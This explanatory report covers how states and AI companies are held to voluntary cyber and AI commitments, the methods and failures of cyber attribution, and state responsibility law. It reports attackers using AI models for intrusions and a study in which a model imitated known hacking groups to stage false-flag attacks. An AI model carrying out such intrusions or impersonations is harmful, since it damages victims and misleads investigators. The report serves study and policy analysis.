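# Enforcement, Accountability and Attribution in Voluntary Cyber and AI Commitments

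## What states and companies have promised, and what holding them to it requires

Governments use computer networks to spy on one another, disrupt services and occasionally cause damage. At the United Nations, they have agreed on 11 rules of responsible behaviour in cyberspace, which diplomats call the cyber norms. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have also made promises since 2023, mostly to governments. They have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, tell the public what they find and protect the models from theft. Neither set of promises is legally binding, so no court can order a state or a company to keep them, and there are no inspectors or fixed penalties.

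Accountability means detecting a breach, tracing it to an actor, judging it against a standard and responding with a consequence. In cyber operations, the tracing, called attribution, is often the hard part. Researchers disagree about whether these commitments need better attribution, firmer consequences, stronger reputational pressure or binding law. Weighing those answers requires knowing exactly what states and companies have promised.

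### Voluntary commitments, treaties, statutes and contracts

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a state or a company that no court can enforce as such. Voluntary commitments between states are also called political commitments.

A treaty is an agreement between states under international law. A state that breaks one commits a legal wrong and owes the injured state reparation, even if no court can hear the case (the International Court of Justice needs the consent of both sides). A statute is a law passed by a legislature that binds everyone within its scope, whether or not they agreed to it, and a regulator or court can act on a breach. A contract binds only its parties, but a party harmed by a breach can sue. If a state or company breaks a voluntary commitment, others may protest, stop cooperating with it or think less of it, but the promise alone gives nobody a legal claim.

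*Creating Accountability for Global Cyber Norms*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, uses the phrase "politically binding". The phrase describes the same thing as "voluntary", though it may sound stronger. Governments gave their word in a public forum, and other governments may reproach them for breaking it.

Companies have the same freedom. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists the ways they can use it: a company can decline to take part, sign and change nothing, carry out some of what it promised, or act in a way that outsiders cannot verify. The companies that made commitments to the White House in 2023 said these would last until regulation on the same issues came into force. The commitments remained in place after President Biden's executive order on AI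 was revoked.

### From an expert report to a permanent forum

UN documents use the term "information and communications technologies", or ICTs, for what most people call "cyber". The General Assembly noted in 1999 that states could use these technologies in ways that threaten international stability. *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* (Kastelic, 2026) describes the talks governments have held since then, in six groups of governmental experts with limited membership and two open-ended working groups that any member state could join. The second expert group reported in 2010 that states lacked a shared understanding of which norms applied. The third concluded in 2013 that international law applies to states' use of ICTs.

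The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) contains 11 "voluntary, non-binding norms". The group, the fourth of its kind, had experts from 20 states, including China, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. It met four times between July 2014 and June 2015 and adopted the report by consensus. Later that year the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a resolution calling on all member states to be guided by the report in their use of information and communications technologies.

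The agreement was fragile. Tensions between the leading cyber powers rose, and the next expert group, in 2016–17, failed to produce a report (ICT4Peace, 2021). The UN process then split into a new expert group of 25 states and a working group open to all member states. Both finished successfully in 2021. In the working group, all member states endorsed the norms by consensus, this time after a negotiation they could all take part in. The expert group wrote guidance on what governments should do to follow each norm.

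A second working group, chaired by Burhan Gafoor of Singapore, ran from 2021 to 2025. According to Kastelic, no state is on record as explicitly opposing the norms. Several, including Russia, Cuba, Nicaragua and Iran, questioned their effectiveness or legitimacy and wanted to discuss new norms or binding instruments. Most states that spoke on the subject in 2023 thought the existing norms sufficient and wanted to put them into practice. The group added no norms to the existing eleven, but the United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025), which the group adopted on 11 July 2025, said that states could develop further norms while implementing the existing ones.

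On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly endorsed that report in a resolution, *Open-ended working group on security* (United Nations, 2025), and asked the Secretary-General to support a permanent successor to the working group from 2026, which diplomats call the Global Mechanism. Its chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, explained that it takes decisions by consensus (Digital Watch, *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*, 2026). Its plan of work provides for one week of plenary meetings and one week of thematic group meetings a year, with a review conference every five years. The first plenary took place on 20–24 July 2026, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, has scheduled the first thematic groups for 7–11 December 2026. The thematic groups hear expert briefings, hold discussions and draft recommendations, but they do not investigate incidents or rule on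 breaches.

### The 11 norms

The experts of 2015 gave the norms a purpose that bears directly on accountability. Norms set standards, they wrote, and "allow the international community to assess the activities and intentions of States". Several of the norms concern critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as power grids, water supplies and hospitals that the public depends on. Each state decides for itself which of its systems count. In the order and lettering of the United Nations report, the norms are these:

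- (a) States should cooperate on measures that make the use of ICTs more stable and secure, and should prevent harmful practices.
- (b) After an incident, states "should consider all relevant information". That covers the wider setting in which the event took place, "the challenges of attribution in the ICT environment", and how serious and far-reaching the consequences are.
- (c) A state "should not knowingly allow" anyone to use its territory for "internationally wrongful acts using ICTs", that is, for cyber operations that break international law.
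- (d) States should work out how best to exchange information, help one another and prosecute terrorists and criminals who use ICTs, and should consider whether this calls for new measures.
- (e) States should respect human rights online, free speech among them, as UN resolutions on the internet and on privacy set them out.
- (f) A state "should not conduct or knowingly support" ICT activity that breaches its obligations under international law and "intentionally damages critical infrastructure", or that in some other way impairs such infrastructure in serving the public.
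- (g) States should take appropriate measures to protect their own critical infrastructure from ICT threats, with attention to an earlier General Assembly resolution on a global culture of cybersecurity.
- (h) A state should respond to appropriate requests for help from another state whose critical infrastructure is under attack. It should also respond to appropriate requests to curb attacks on such infrastructure that come from its own territory, with due regard for sovereignty.
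- (i) States should take reasonable steps to keep the supply chain sound, so that users can trust the products they buy, and should try to stop the spread of malicious tools and hidden functions.
- (j) States should encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities, the flaws in software or hardware that attackers exploit, and should share known remedies.
- (k) A state should not harm another state's authorised emergency response teams, the specialists who deal with cyber incidents, and should not use its own teams for attacks.

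Every item on the list uses "should". In a separate chapter on international law in the same report, the experts wrote that states "must not use proxies to commit internationally wrongful acts". A proxy is a criminal group, contractor or volunteer group that acts for a state or with its tolerance. The experts used "should" for voluntary commitments and "must" for what they took to be existing law.

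Norm (f) is the nearest thing on the list to a ban on attacking another country's power grid, but it covers only activity that already violates international law. The experts also wrote that norms do not seek to prohibit otherwise lawful action, so norm (f) forbids little that was not already forbidden. It does give victims a statement, endorsed by every government, that they can compare with an attacker's conduct.

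Norm (c) reaches further, because it applies to a state that did nothing itself. According to the expert group that reported in 2021, a government that knows of a wrongful operation running from or through its territory, or receives notice of one in good faith, should take all reasonable and feasible steps to detect, investigate and deal with it. It is not expected to monitor all traffic within its borders. A government that receives such a notice should acknowledge it, but doing so does not mean that it agrees with the contents. CSIS calls this norm vital, on the ground that responsibility follows from a state's control over its own territory, which makes it easier to hold a government politically responsible. Under the United Nations guidance of 2021, however, the fact that an incident comes from a state's territory does not "of itself" make that state responsible for it. Because the norm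 includes the word "knowingly", an accused government can also reply that it did not know.

According to CSIS, norm (b) began as a Russian proposal, which Russia intended as a basis for objecting to later efforts to attribute an incident to a state. The 2021 experts gave the norm more content. They wrote that a victim state should consider an incident's technical features, its scale and impact, the wider context and the results of any consultation with the other states concerned, and should have substantiated facts for all of these. The 2015 report also says that accusations against states "should be substantiated" and warns that traffic from a country's networks may not be enough to attribute an act to its government. Neither group specified how much evidence is enough or who decides.

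### What AI companies have pledged

AI companies have signed a series of separate pledges with overlapping signatories, and have no single text like the 11 norms. This report takes the membership of the 2023 White House group from Wang and colleagues, and the details of the Paris Call from The Next Web's November 2026 article *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*.

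| Date | Signatories | Type of promise |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | White House Voluntary Commitments: eight promises on product safety, security and public trust |
| September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | The same eight promises |
| May 2024 | 16 companies at first, among them Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, from a summit in Seoul: assess severe risks and publish a plan for handling them |
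| July 2024 | Apple | The White House promises of 2023 |
| November 2026 | Ten companies, among them Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, together with six countries | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security: outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents |

The list also includes a 2026 White House accord and some narrower or more general texts. The G7 and the Canadian government each issued a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, and in 2024 the White House obtained commitments against image-based sexual abuse.

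### Accountability in four steps

To hold anyone to such a promise, somebody has to detect a possible violation, trace it to whoever was responsible, judge it against a clear standard, and impose a consequence. The order matters because a government that retaliates before tracing an attack may punish the wrong country. States and AI companies tend to escape accountability at different steps.

Ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, is easy to detect because the attackers have to tell the victim about the attack in order to collect. But the victim does not learn who they are, or whether a government ordered the attack, hired the people who carried it out or simply left them alone. *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a set of summaries by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that speakers at the Global Mechanism's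 first plenary pointed to ransomware attacks in Ireland in 2021 and Tonga in 2023. States at the same meeting said that it is getting harder to distinguish between state operations, criminal groups and politically motivated hackers, and that governments use proxies so they can plausibly deny their part.

In 2023, the AI companies that signed voluntary commitments with the White House promised, among other things, to protect their unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model. Part of that promise is a programme to detect insiders who might take them. The names of the signatories are public, but only people inside a company can see whether it runs such a programme and whether the programme works. Wang and colleagues faced this problem when they scored the signatories, because they could use only what the companies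 had published. They acknowledge that a company might keep its promise and publish no evidence, sometimes for sound security reasons. A score of zero on a point meant that they had found no adequate public documentation, not that they had found a breach.

The contrast holds often enough that the main problem is attribution for states and detection for companies. But sometimes a state's conduct is as hidden as its identity, because a spy who quietly copies files may go unnoticed for a long time.

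Attribution takes several forms. Technical attribution identifies the machines and people behind an operation. Political attribution is a government's decision to blame a particular state. According to CSIS, that decision requires enough information to persuade leaders and the public, which is less than a court would require. Legal attribution is a finding that a state is responsible for the act under international law. Public attribution is a government's open naming of the actor it holds responsible.

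Once the actor is known, judging the act requires a clear standard. The cyber norms often use words such as "appropriate" and "reasonable", which an accuser and an accused can interpret differently in good faith. The AI pledges can be vaguer still. Wang and colleagues found that the White House text had no test that could settle whether a company had done enough, so they split its eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions. One commitment they had to assess was "empowering trust and safety teams". The scope of the promises also changed, since in July 2023 they covered models more powerful than any then on the market, but by September they covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best.

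The last requirement is a consequence for breaking a commitment and a body with the authority to impose it. CSIS describes the lack of such a body as a shortcoming of the UN norms. The Security Council has this role in theory, but its members have competing interests, and governments hesitate to approve coercive measures over incidents where the culprit can deny involvement and the damage is usually small. The 2023 White House commitments had no such body, even in theory. The Biden administration said it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities", but it set up no mechanism to monitor them, and the commitments carried no penalty for a company that fell short.

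## How a cyber operation is traced to an actor, and where the tracing fails

Before one government can credibly accuse another of breaking a cyber norm, someone has to work out who carried out the operation. Investigators seldom catch attackers in the act, so they work from the evidence attackers leave behind. *Whodunit in Cyberspace* (Kuehn, Decker and Rauhut, 2023) divides this work into identifying the machines used, the people who operated them, and the party ultimately responsible, which may be a government. Investigators can identify the machines, and even their operators, without finding out who ordered the operation.

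Uncertainty tends to grow as an investigation proceeds. Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, note that forensic evidence can often show how intruders got in, whereas their motive is a matter of hypotheses and judgement. They also argue that attribution is a matter of degree, rather than a case being either solved or unsolved. How far it gets depends partly on how much money and skill the victim commits, which in turn depends on the damage, so a company that lost nothing obvious may never look for the culprit.

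### From the victim's machines to a suspect

An investigation usually starts with "indicators of compromise", traces of an intrusion such as a malicious file or a connection to a suspicious internet address. Forensic specialists use these and system logs to reconstruct what the attackers did. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2025), American investigators first examine the attackers' methods, their malware and what the malware did, such as recording keystrokes or encrypting files. They then look for the infrastructure behind the attack, such as the command-and-control servers that attackers use to send instructions to their malware.

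Addresses and files are weak evidence of identity because attackers can easily replace them. Investigators therefore compare the attackers' methods and software with those they have seen before. This can work because many attackers reuse their malware and tools, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes that many are repeat players. A program that a group wrote for itself, or a server that it rented for an earlier operation, can link a new intrusion to an old one. Security companies give each group a codename or number, such as APT28 (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat"). According to the Congressional Research Service, these companies have generally named groups this way and avoided naming states.

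Groups are less distinctive than this method suggests. *From IOCs to Group Profiles* (Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero, 2025) examined two public databases of hacking groups. In ATT&CK, which the American non-profit MITRE maintains, only 34% of the 152 groups used a technique that no other listed group used. A larger share, 73%, used software that no other listed group used, but in Malpedia, which covers 800 groups, only 24% did. Even after the paper combined both databases and added techniques and exploited vulnerabilities from published reports, 64% of the groups had no behaviour unique to them.

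Both databases are incomplete, so some little-studied groups may have distinctive habits that nobody has recorded. A habit that looks unique may also turn up in another group once analysts publish more reports. An unusual combination of common habits may still identify a group.

The choice of victim gives further clues. An intruder who ignores bank details and copies the files of exiled dissidents probably works for someone with a political interest in those dissidents. *Six Signals for Threat Attribution*, a practitioner's guide, lists the victim and the apparent purpose of the targeting alongside the attackers' methods, tools, infrastructure and "identity artifacts". Logs and the time stamps in malware may also show that the operators kept office hours and took certain days off, a pattern that fits some countries better than others. Both kinds of evidence are weak on their own, since several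 governments may want the same secrets, many countries share a time zone, and attackers can work at night or change a time stamp.

Governments can add evidence that victims do not have. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (Lin, 2016) lists human sources, signals intelligence (mostly intercepted communications), history and geopolitics alongside technical forensics. An intercepted conversation in which an officer discusses the operation may identify the actor when months of work on the malware have not. Rid and Buchanan observe that intelligence sometimes alerts officials to an operation before any technical trace appears, and that investigators then search the machines with a suspect already in mind. This saves time but makes it easier to overlook evidence against their theory.

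### The confidence level and the decision to publish

Analysts normally attach a confidence level to their conclusion. In the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service, high confidence means that investigators believe beyond a reasonable doubt that the named party is responsible and see no viable alternative. Moderate confidence means that they find the evidence clear and convincing, although alternatives are possible. Low confidence means that the evidence points to a particular actor but has significant gaps. Some of these phrases come from law, but the evidence has not been tested in court.

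The government then has to decide whether to name the attacker publicly. Kuehn and colleagues call this a strategic choice and note that governments publicly attribute very few incidents, although malicious incidents are widespread. A government may prefer to respond covertly, or may fear exposing how it obtained its evidence. It may name the attacker to reaffirm a norm or deter further attacks, though doing so may not have that effect.

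Deciding how much evidence to publish is hard for a government because the most convincing evidence is often the most damaging to reveal. If it publishes an intercepted message, the other side learns which channel the government can read and stops using it. If it publishes something that only a few officials knew, it may expose an informant. *Opportunities for Public and Private Attribution of Cyber Operations* (Derian-Toth, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) describes a trade-off in which too little evidence may leave others doubting that the government has found the real culprit, and too much can reveal classified sources and methods. Security companies usually publish more of their reasoning, but according to the Congressional Research Service they usually lack access to classified intelligence that could confirm it.

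The public therefore often sees only the weaker part of the case, or none of it. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, by the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, found that only some of the official statements it studied mentioned evidence and few gave a confidence level. Indictments are an exception. The Congressional Research Service notes that government sources of this kind usually make some of their evidence public, and it ranks indictments just below a court's finding of guilt and above an official statement.

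Accused governments take advantage of this gap. In 2021 the United States and its allies blamed Chinese state actors for exploiting flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software. A Chinese spokesperson replied that the technical details they had released "do not constitute a complete chain of evidence". The same year, President Putin complained that Russia's accusers had never produced any proof. Kuehn and colleagues, who report both replies, are not surprised by the denials, but they accept that missing evidence and low confidence are valid grounds for criticism. Publishing more evidence does not help if it is poor. They cite Grizzly Steppe, a US government report of December 2016 on Russian hacking, as faulty, and warn that such mistakes also cast doubt on later accusations.

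### False flags

A false flag is evidence that attackers plant to make their operation look like someone else's. On 9 February 2018, malware later named Olympic Destroyer disrupted computer systems at the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, before the opening ceremony. Some researchers saw similarities with Chinese groups, and others with Lazarus, a North Korean group.

Analysts at the Russian security company Kaspersky tested the Lazarus theory and described their work on its research blog, Securelist. The malware's file-wiping component contained a "Rich header", a little-known record that Microsoft's programming tools add to a program to list the tools used to build it. The record was identical to one in earlier Lazarus malware, which seemed to show that the same people had built both. But it described a program made with a 1990s version of Microsoft's software, while the code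 itself came from the 2010 version. The attackers had copied the record from Lazarus. Kaspersky also found a second copy of the malware, apparently compiled after the attack on hotels in Pyeongchang, with a genuine record, probably because the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to fake it.

The discovery removed the best evidence against North Korea but did not show who was responsible. In March 2018, Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* called authorship "still an open question", but noted that a Russian-speaking group had used some of the same methods before. Axios' *Olympic Destroyer malware a false flag operation* (2018) said a mistaken US accusation against North Korea could have led to sanctions or even war.

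The attackers failed because a forger has to make every detail consistent, and they overlooked some. Their failure may make forgery look easier to detect than it is, since a perfect forgery would not be recorded as one. Kaspersky's analysts distrusted the match from the start because it "seemed too good to be true", and they were right. But an investigator who treats every strong clue as a plant will sometimes miss the real culprit.

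### Shared tools, and a worked example

Attackers can mislead an investigator without forging anything if they use the same tools as everyone else. Two other components of Olympic Destroyer shared a good deal of code with known malware only because they and the malware all drew on Mimikatz, a freely available program for extracting passwords. According to Saha and colleagues, groups adopt common tools because they are convenient and cheap, and sometimes to hide who they are. Similarly, once a group's private toolkit has leaked onto the internet, finding traces of it no longer shows that the group was involved.

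Leaks and shared tools also create the illusion that several clues agree. The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate this with Bayes' rule, a formula for updating an opinion on new evidence. In its simplest form, the odds that a suspect is guilty after a clue equal the odds before it, multiplied by how many times more likely the clue is if the suspect is guilty than if not.

Suppose that an investigator thinks it as likely as not that actor A was responsible, which makes the starting odds 1 to 1. The investigator finds a familiar piece of code, a familiar way of hiding files and a familiar encryption method. Each is five times likelier if A is guilty. If the three clues are independent, the calculation is:

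1 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 125

The odds are 125 to 1, which is a probability of 125/126, or about 99%.

Now suppose that all three clues come from one leaked toolkit. Anyone who uses the toolkit leaves all three, so after the first clue the other two add nothing. The three count once:

1 × 5 = 5

The odds are 5 to 1, a probability of 5/6, or about 83%. An investigator who does not know about the leak will report near-certainty despite a one-in-six chance of blaming the wrong actor.

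Even 83% may be too high. After a leak, other attackers can use the toolkit too, so its traces may no longer be five times likelier if A is guilty than if A is innocent. The starting odds also matter. With ten equally plausible suspects, the odds against A start at 9 to 1, and a single factor of five raises the probability of guilt to only about 36%. Analysts rarely have figures like these, but they still have to judge whether their clues are independent.

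### Proxies and delay

Investigators may identify the hackers correctly and still not know whether a government was behind them. Kuehn and colleagues consider this link to a government, more than any technical matter, the main source of uncertainty today. Governments can use the uncertainty. In May 2017, after Russia had repeatedly denied involvement, President Putin suggested that "patriotically minded" private Russian hackers might have interfered in the 2016 US election. *International Cybertorts* (Crootof, 2018) calls the remark startling. Putin acknowledged that the hackers might be Russian without accepting any responsibility for what they did.

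A contractor's commercial ties can help investigators link an operation to a government. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes a group that the FBI calls QTFY, which built a platform for scanning other people's networks and a relay for disguising the source of traffic. The US Justice Department seized the web domains behind both in August 2026. QTFY worked for a company in Nanjing whose clients included China's Ministry of State Security and armed forces. These ties are a strong reason to suspect the Chinese state, but they do not show who ordered any particular break-in.

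QTFY began operating in May 2018, about eight years before the seizure. Part of such a delay comes before anyone notices the intrusion. RedOctober, a spying operation against diplomatic missions, lasted more than five years, according to *Due diligence in cyberspace* (Kastelic, 2021). More time passes while analysts check their theories and governments decide what to do. On 19 October 2020, two years and eight months after the attack on the Pyeongchang Games, the British government publicly blamed Russia for it, according to *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, a case page from CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre associated with NATO.

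In the meantime, companies delete logs, attackers abandon servers, and any response loses its connection with the act. But a quick answer can be wrong. If Kaspersky had announced the match with Lazarus on the day it found it, four days after the attack, it would have accused the wrong group.

### What AI does to attribution

AI weakens some of the evidence that investigators rely on. Skill was traditionally one sign of a state-backed group, because few others could run a complicated operation. The AI company Anthropic studied more than 800 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the usual indicators of an attacker's sophistication were becoming less reliable, because AI lets less skilled people carry out technically complex operations (IANS, *AI is making cyberattacks more autonomous, harder to assess*, 2026). Google has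 given a similar warning, according to Townsend's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026).

Programmers and hackers have habits in how they write code, choose words and organise their work, and these can help investigators identify them. The Al Habtoor Research Centre argues that AI removes much of this evidence, making it harder to distinguish a government from its proxy or from a well-organised criminal group. In *When AI Agents Attack*, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) think existing methods of attribution can still work but are becoming more vulnerable to false signals and errors that AI systems generate.

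*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2026) tested whether AI could imitate particular hacking groups. Claude Opus 4.6 was given the published profiles of five Russian, Chinese and North Korean groups and attacked two simulated networks defended by another AI. The paper reports that the attacks in all 20 experiments began with the same three techniques: active scanning, a search for network services and repeated password guessing. Differences between the imitated groups appeared only later, and only on the office network, where the attackers got further. There, between 55% and 80% of the techniques in each attack matched the profile of the group being imitated. The paper concludes that anyone with access to a suitable model can now carry out a false-flag attack.

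The experiment supports this less well than it supports a more modest claim, that attackers who use the same AI may look alike at the start and so leave an investigator with fewer useful clues. Groups share so many techniques that an attack could match the intended group's profile at 80% and match several others nearly as well. The AI attackers also did not write their own malware, send targeted phishing emails, encrypt their command traffic or cover their tracks, all of which an investigator would examine. All the main tests used one attacking model and one system for directing it.

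AI can also create evidence, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can see the instructions attackers give it, which the victim cannot. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers had used its model Claude for an estimated 80–90% of the work in a large intrusion campaign, and attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic could observe the attackers in a way that previously only a spy agency might have, but outsiders again had to trust evidence they could not inspect. China denied any responsibility, and its embassy in Washington accused the United States of using cybersecurity to smear it.

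Investigators lose this source of evidence when attackers run a freely downloadable model on their own machines or use a provider that does not report abuse. Lee argues that the developers of Chinese models do not report criminal incidents involving their products, so operations that use them are harder to trace. In July 2026, attackers used an AI tool with up to eight agents to break into at least 85 accounts in Taiwanese government systems over four days and copy more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli security company Dream, which described the attack, could not determine which model the attackers used. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the intrusion but named no source.

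Attackers who use AI may leave other traces. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* gives the example of LAMEHUG, malware that queries a language model. Investigators who find these queries in the code know that the attackers used AI, and may be able to ask the provider about the account. Careless use of AI also helps investigators. Coker (2026), in *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks*, reports that Selena Larson, a researcher at the security company Proofpoint, thinks attackers' reliance on AI has led to many mistakes, with little sign of greater sophistication. Larson was discussing the quality of attacks, but investigators often depend on mistakes, as the second copy of Olympic Destroyer showed.

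Defenders can use AI to analyse the evidence. In *AURA* (2025), the best of four language models named the right group first in 63% of cases, choosing from more than 150 groups, and all four were better at naming the country. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) found that models were better at explaining how an incident had happened than at identifying who was behind it. Both tests used models such as GPT-4o that are far behind those of late 2026, so their scores don't show the limits of current systems. A better model could compare more cases and notice that two clues have a common origin, but it still could not obtain a government order that was never written down.

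### When a state is legally responsible

A legal claim requires more than a political accusation. The accusing government has to show that the conduct broke an international obligation and that it legally counts as the other state's own. The main rules are in the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Courts and governments treat many of the articles as statements of existing law, although they are not a treaty.

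The simplest case is an attack by a state's own officials. Under Article 4, the conduct of a state organ, such as a ministry or an army unit, counts as the state's own conduct. If investigators prove that a military intelligence unit carried out an operation, they do not have to show that a minister approved it.

Proxies fall mainly under Article 8, which covers people who act "on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" a state. The International Court of Justice set a demanding test for control in 1986, in Nicaragua v. United States. The United States had financed, trained and armed the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The court held that this support did not make the United States responsible for the rebels' violations of humanitarian law. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the violations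 took place.

The court confirmed the effective control test in 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. The test requires a state to have controlled the particular operation. The court rejected a looser standard, "overall control", which an international criminal tribunal had used and which is met if a state helped to organise and plan a group's activities in general.

Under this test, money, tools and a friendly relationship with an intelligence service are probably not enough to attribute a hacking contractor's operation to the state. The victim would need to prove that officials instructed the contractor to carry out the operation or controlled it while it was under way. An order to break into a named ministry would be enough, but a government that hires a proxy to deny involvement has good reason to leave no evidence of one. Merely tolerating a criminal group does not meet the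 test.

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) argues that nobody is clearly accountable for operations an AI system initiates, partly because the laws of war assume a human operator. This accountability gap seems narrower when a state deploys the system itself. If an army unit releases an AI agent, that decision is already the state's conduct under Article 4. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) proposes separate findings on whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment. It relies on a documented authorisation to identify who deployed the system, but the attacking state would hold that document and the victim would rarely see it.

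The standard of proof is unsettled, and the International Court of Justice does not apply the same one in every case. It has demanded fully conclusive evidence for charges as grave as genocide. The Corfu Channel case of 1949 concerned mines in Albanian waters that had damaged British warships. The court let Britain rely on indirect evidence because Albania controlled the place where direct evidence would be, but it required that the inferences leave no room for reasonable doubt.

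Most cyber disputes never reach a court, so a victim state that wants to take countermeasures has to judge the evidence itself. Countermeasures are acts that would normally be illegal but that the law permits in response to another state's wrongful act. If the victim blames the wrong state, its own response may be unlawful. Kuehn and colleagues note that governments have no agreed standards of evidence, a gap that some proposals for an international attribution body are meant to fill.

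Governments have also been slow to make legal claims that might clarify the rules. The United States blamed North Korea for the attack on Sony Pictures in 2014 and Russia for the theft of Democratic Party emails before the 2016 election. Crootof points out that the United States never claimed that either operation violated international law. President Obama called the Sony attack "cyber-vandalism". Crootof suggests that states avoid calling such acts unlawful because the precedent might restrict their own operations.

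### The due diligence argument and its critics

A victim that cannot prove that a government ordered an attack may still be able to show that the government failed to stop it. Due diligence is the idea that a state should take reasonable steps to prevent others from using its territory to harm other states. A government that fails to take those steps is responsible for that failure, but the attack is not attributed to it.

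In the Corfu Channel case, the court held Albania responsible without establishing who had laid the mines, because Albania must have known about them and did not warn approaching ships. The court said a state must not "allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts contrary to other states' rights. Kastelic notes that norm (c), the promise not to knowingly allow wrongful cyber operations from one's territory, closely follows this language. The same reasoning would let a ransomware victim bypass the question of who controls a gang. The victim would have to trace the attack to a country, tell its government and show that the government did nothing reasonable in response.

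Governments disagree about whether due diligence is a legal obligation. Kastelic's survey of national positions in 2021 lists Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands and several Latin American countries among those that regarded it as a binding rule. New Zealand was not yet convinced that a specific duty existed for cyber operations. The United Kingdom argued that governments had not yet created such a rule, because they themselves had described norm (c) as non-binding. If due diligence is only a voluntary commitment, a victim state can respond to a breach with unfriendly but lawful steps, such as expelling diplomats, but not with countermeasures.

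States also disagree about what a government must know before the duty applies. New Zealand would apply it only where a state has actual knowledge of an attack, which makes it easy for a state to deny that it knew. Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Romania and Switzerland would include attacks that a state should have known about, so a government with excellent surveillance could not plead ignorance of a gang it could easily have found. Critics reply that governments would then have to monitor network traffic, although the UN experts said in 2021 that they do not expect states to monitor everything. Kastelic adds that the court decisions behind the broader view came from very particular circumstances. Mines in a narrow strait under constant watch are easier to notice than malicious commands in ordinary internet traffic.

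The duty could also fall hardest on poorer countries. Chile holds that states must act to prevent attacks from their territory, which requires laws, trained staff and the means to react quickly. The UN experts took a narrower view in 2021, that a state should try, within its capacity, to end an operation already under way. This is fairer to states with few resources, but it lets a government that does not want to act claim that it cannot.

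Another difficulty is that norm (c) refers to "internationally wrongful acts", which in law only a state can commit. Read strictly, the norm does not cover criminal gangs that act on their own, even though they are the main reason victims want a due diligence rule. Kastelic finds that most national positions and the experts' 2021 guidance do not fit this reading.

Due diligence does not remove the need for technical attribution either. Attackers often send their traffic through several countries, and the norm seems to place the same duty on a country the traffic only crosses as on the one where it began. A transit country may be able to shut down a server but have no power over the people who used it. The attackers can then rent another server elsewhere, and the victim has to start tracing them again.

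## The view that weak attribution is the main obstacle

Even a victim that relies on due diligence has to trace the attack, so attribution seems essential to any accountability. Some researchers conclude that weak attribution is the main reason the cyber norms have so little force. *Disconnects in state cyber behaviour*, published by the Geneva foundation ICT4Peace, calls accountability based on credible attribution "a key missing ingredient" of the international system for responsible behaviour in cyberspace.

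No court can enforce a voluntary commitment. On this view, a violator therefore mainly has to fear the reaction of other governments, and they will react only if they accept that the violator was responsible. Suppose a power grid fails, the victim blames a rival and the rival denies it. A third government cannot tell whether the rival has broken norm (f), the promise not to damage critical infrastructure. It can condemn the attack without blaming anyone, and if it trades with both sides, it has good reason to do no more.

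The accuser also tends to look partisan. Kuehn and colleagues observe that accusers and accused are often on opposite sides of the international debate on cyber norms, and that Russia and China dismiss Western accusations as hypocritical and political. *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), a study from the American research organisation RAND, reviewed several well-known attacks and found that investigators followed no standard method and had no common measure of confidence, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge an accusation on its merits.

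Deniability also allows a government to support the norms in public while breaking them in secret. ICT4Peace suspects that some foreign ministries endorse the norms while military or intelligence units of the same government violate them. If nobody can prove the violation, the government faces no consequences, and other governments learn that they can do the same.

Uncertainty about who is responsible for an attack can discourage even a powerful victim from retaliating. In the early 2000s, hackers broke into American military networks and took helicopter specifications and flight-planning software. The intrusions, known as Titan Rain, led back to internet addresses in China, but someone else could have been using Chinese machines. American leaders usually promise fierce retaliation for foreign attacks, and Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks*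 says they did not retaliate here because attribution was difficult. That may not be the whole explanation, since the hackers were spying and the United States spies on other governments too.

Few people dispute that attribution matters. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) calls it necessary but not sufficient for deterring and punishing attackers. People disagree about how much improving attribution would achieve. Researchers have examined this with game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others do.

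### How one attacker shelters another

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a response that would cost the attacker more than it gains. With only one possible attacker, the calculation is short. Let B be its gain if nobody retaliates, C its loss if somebody does, and R the chance of retaliation. An attack pays on average if (1 − R) × B is greater than R × C, which is the same as:

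R < B / (B + C)

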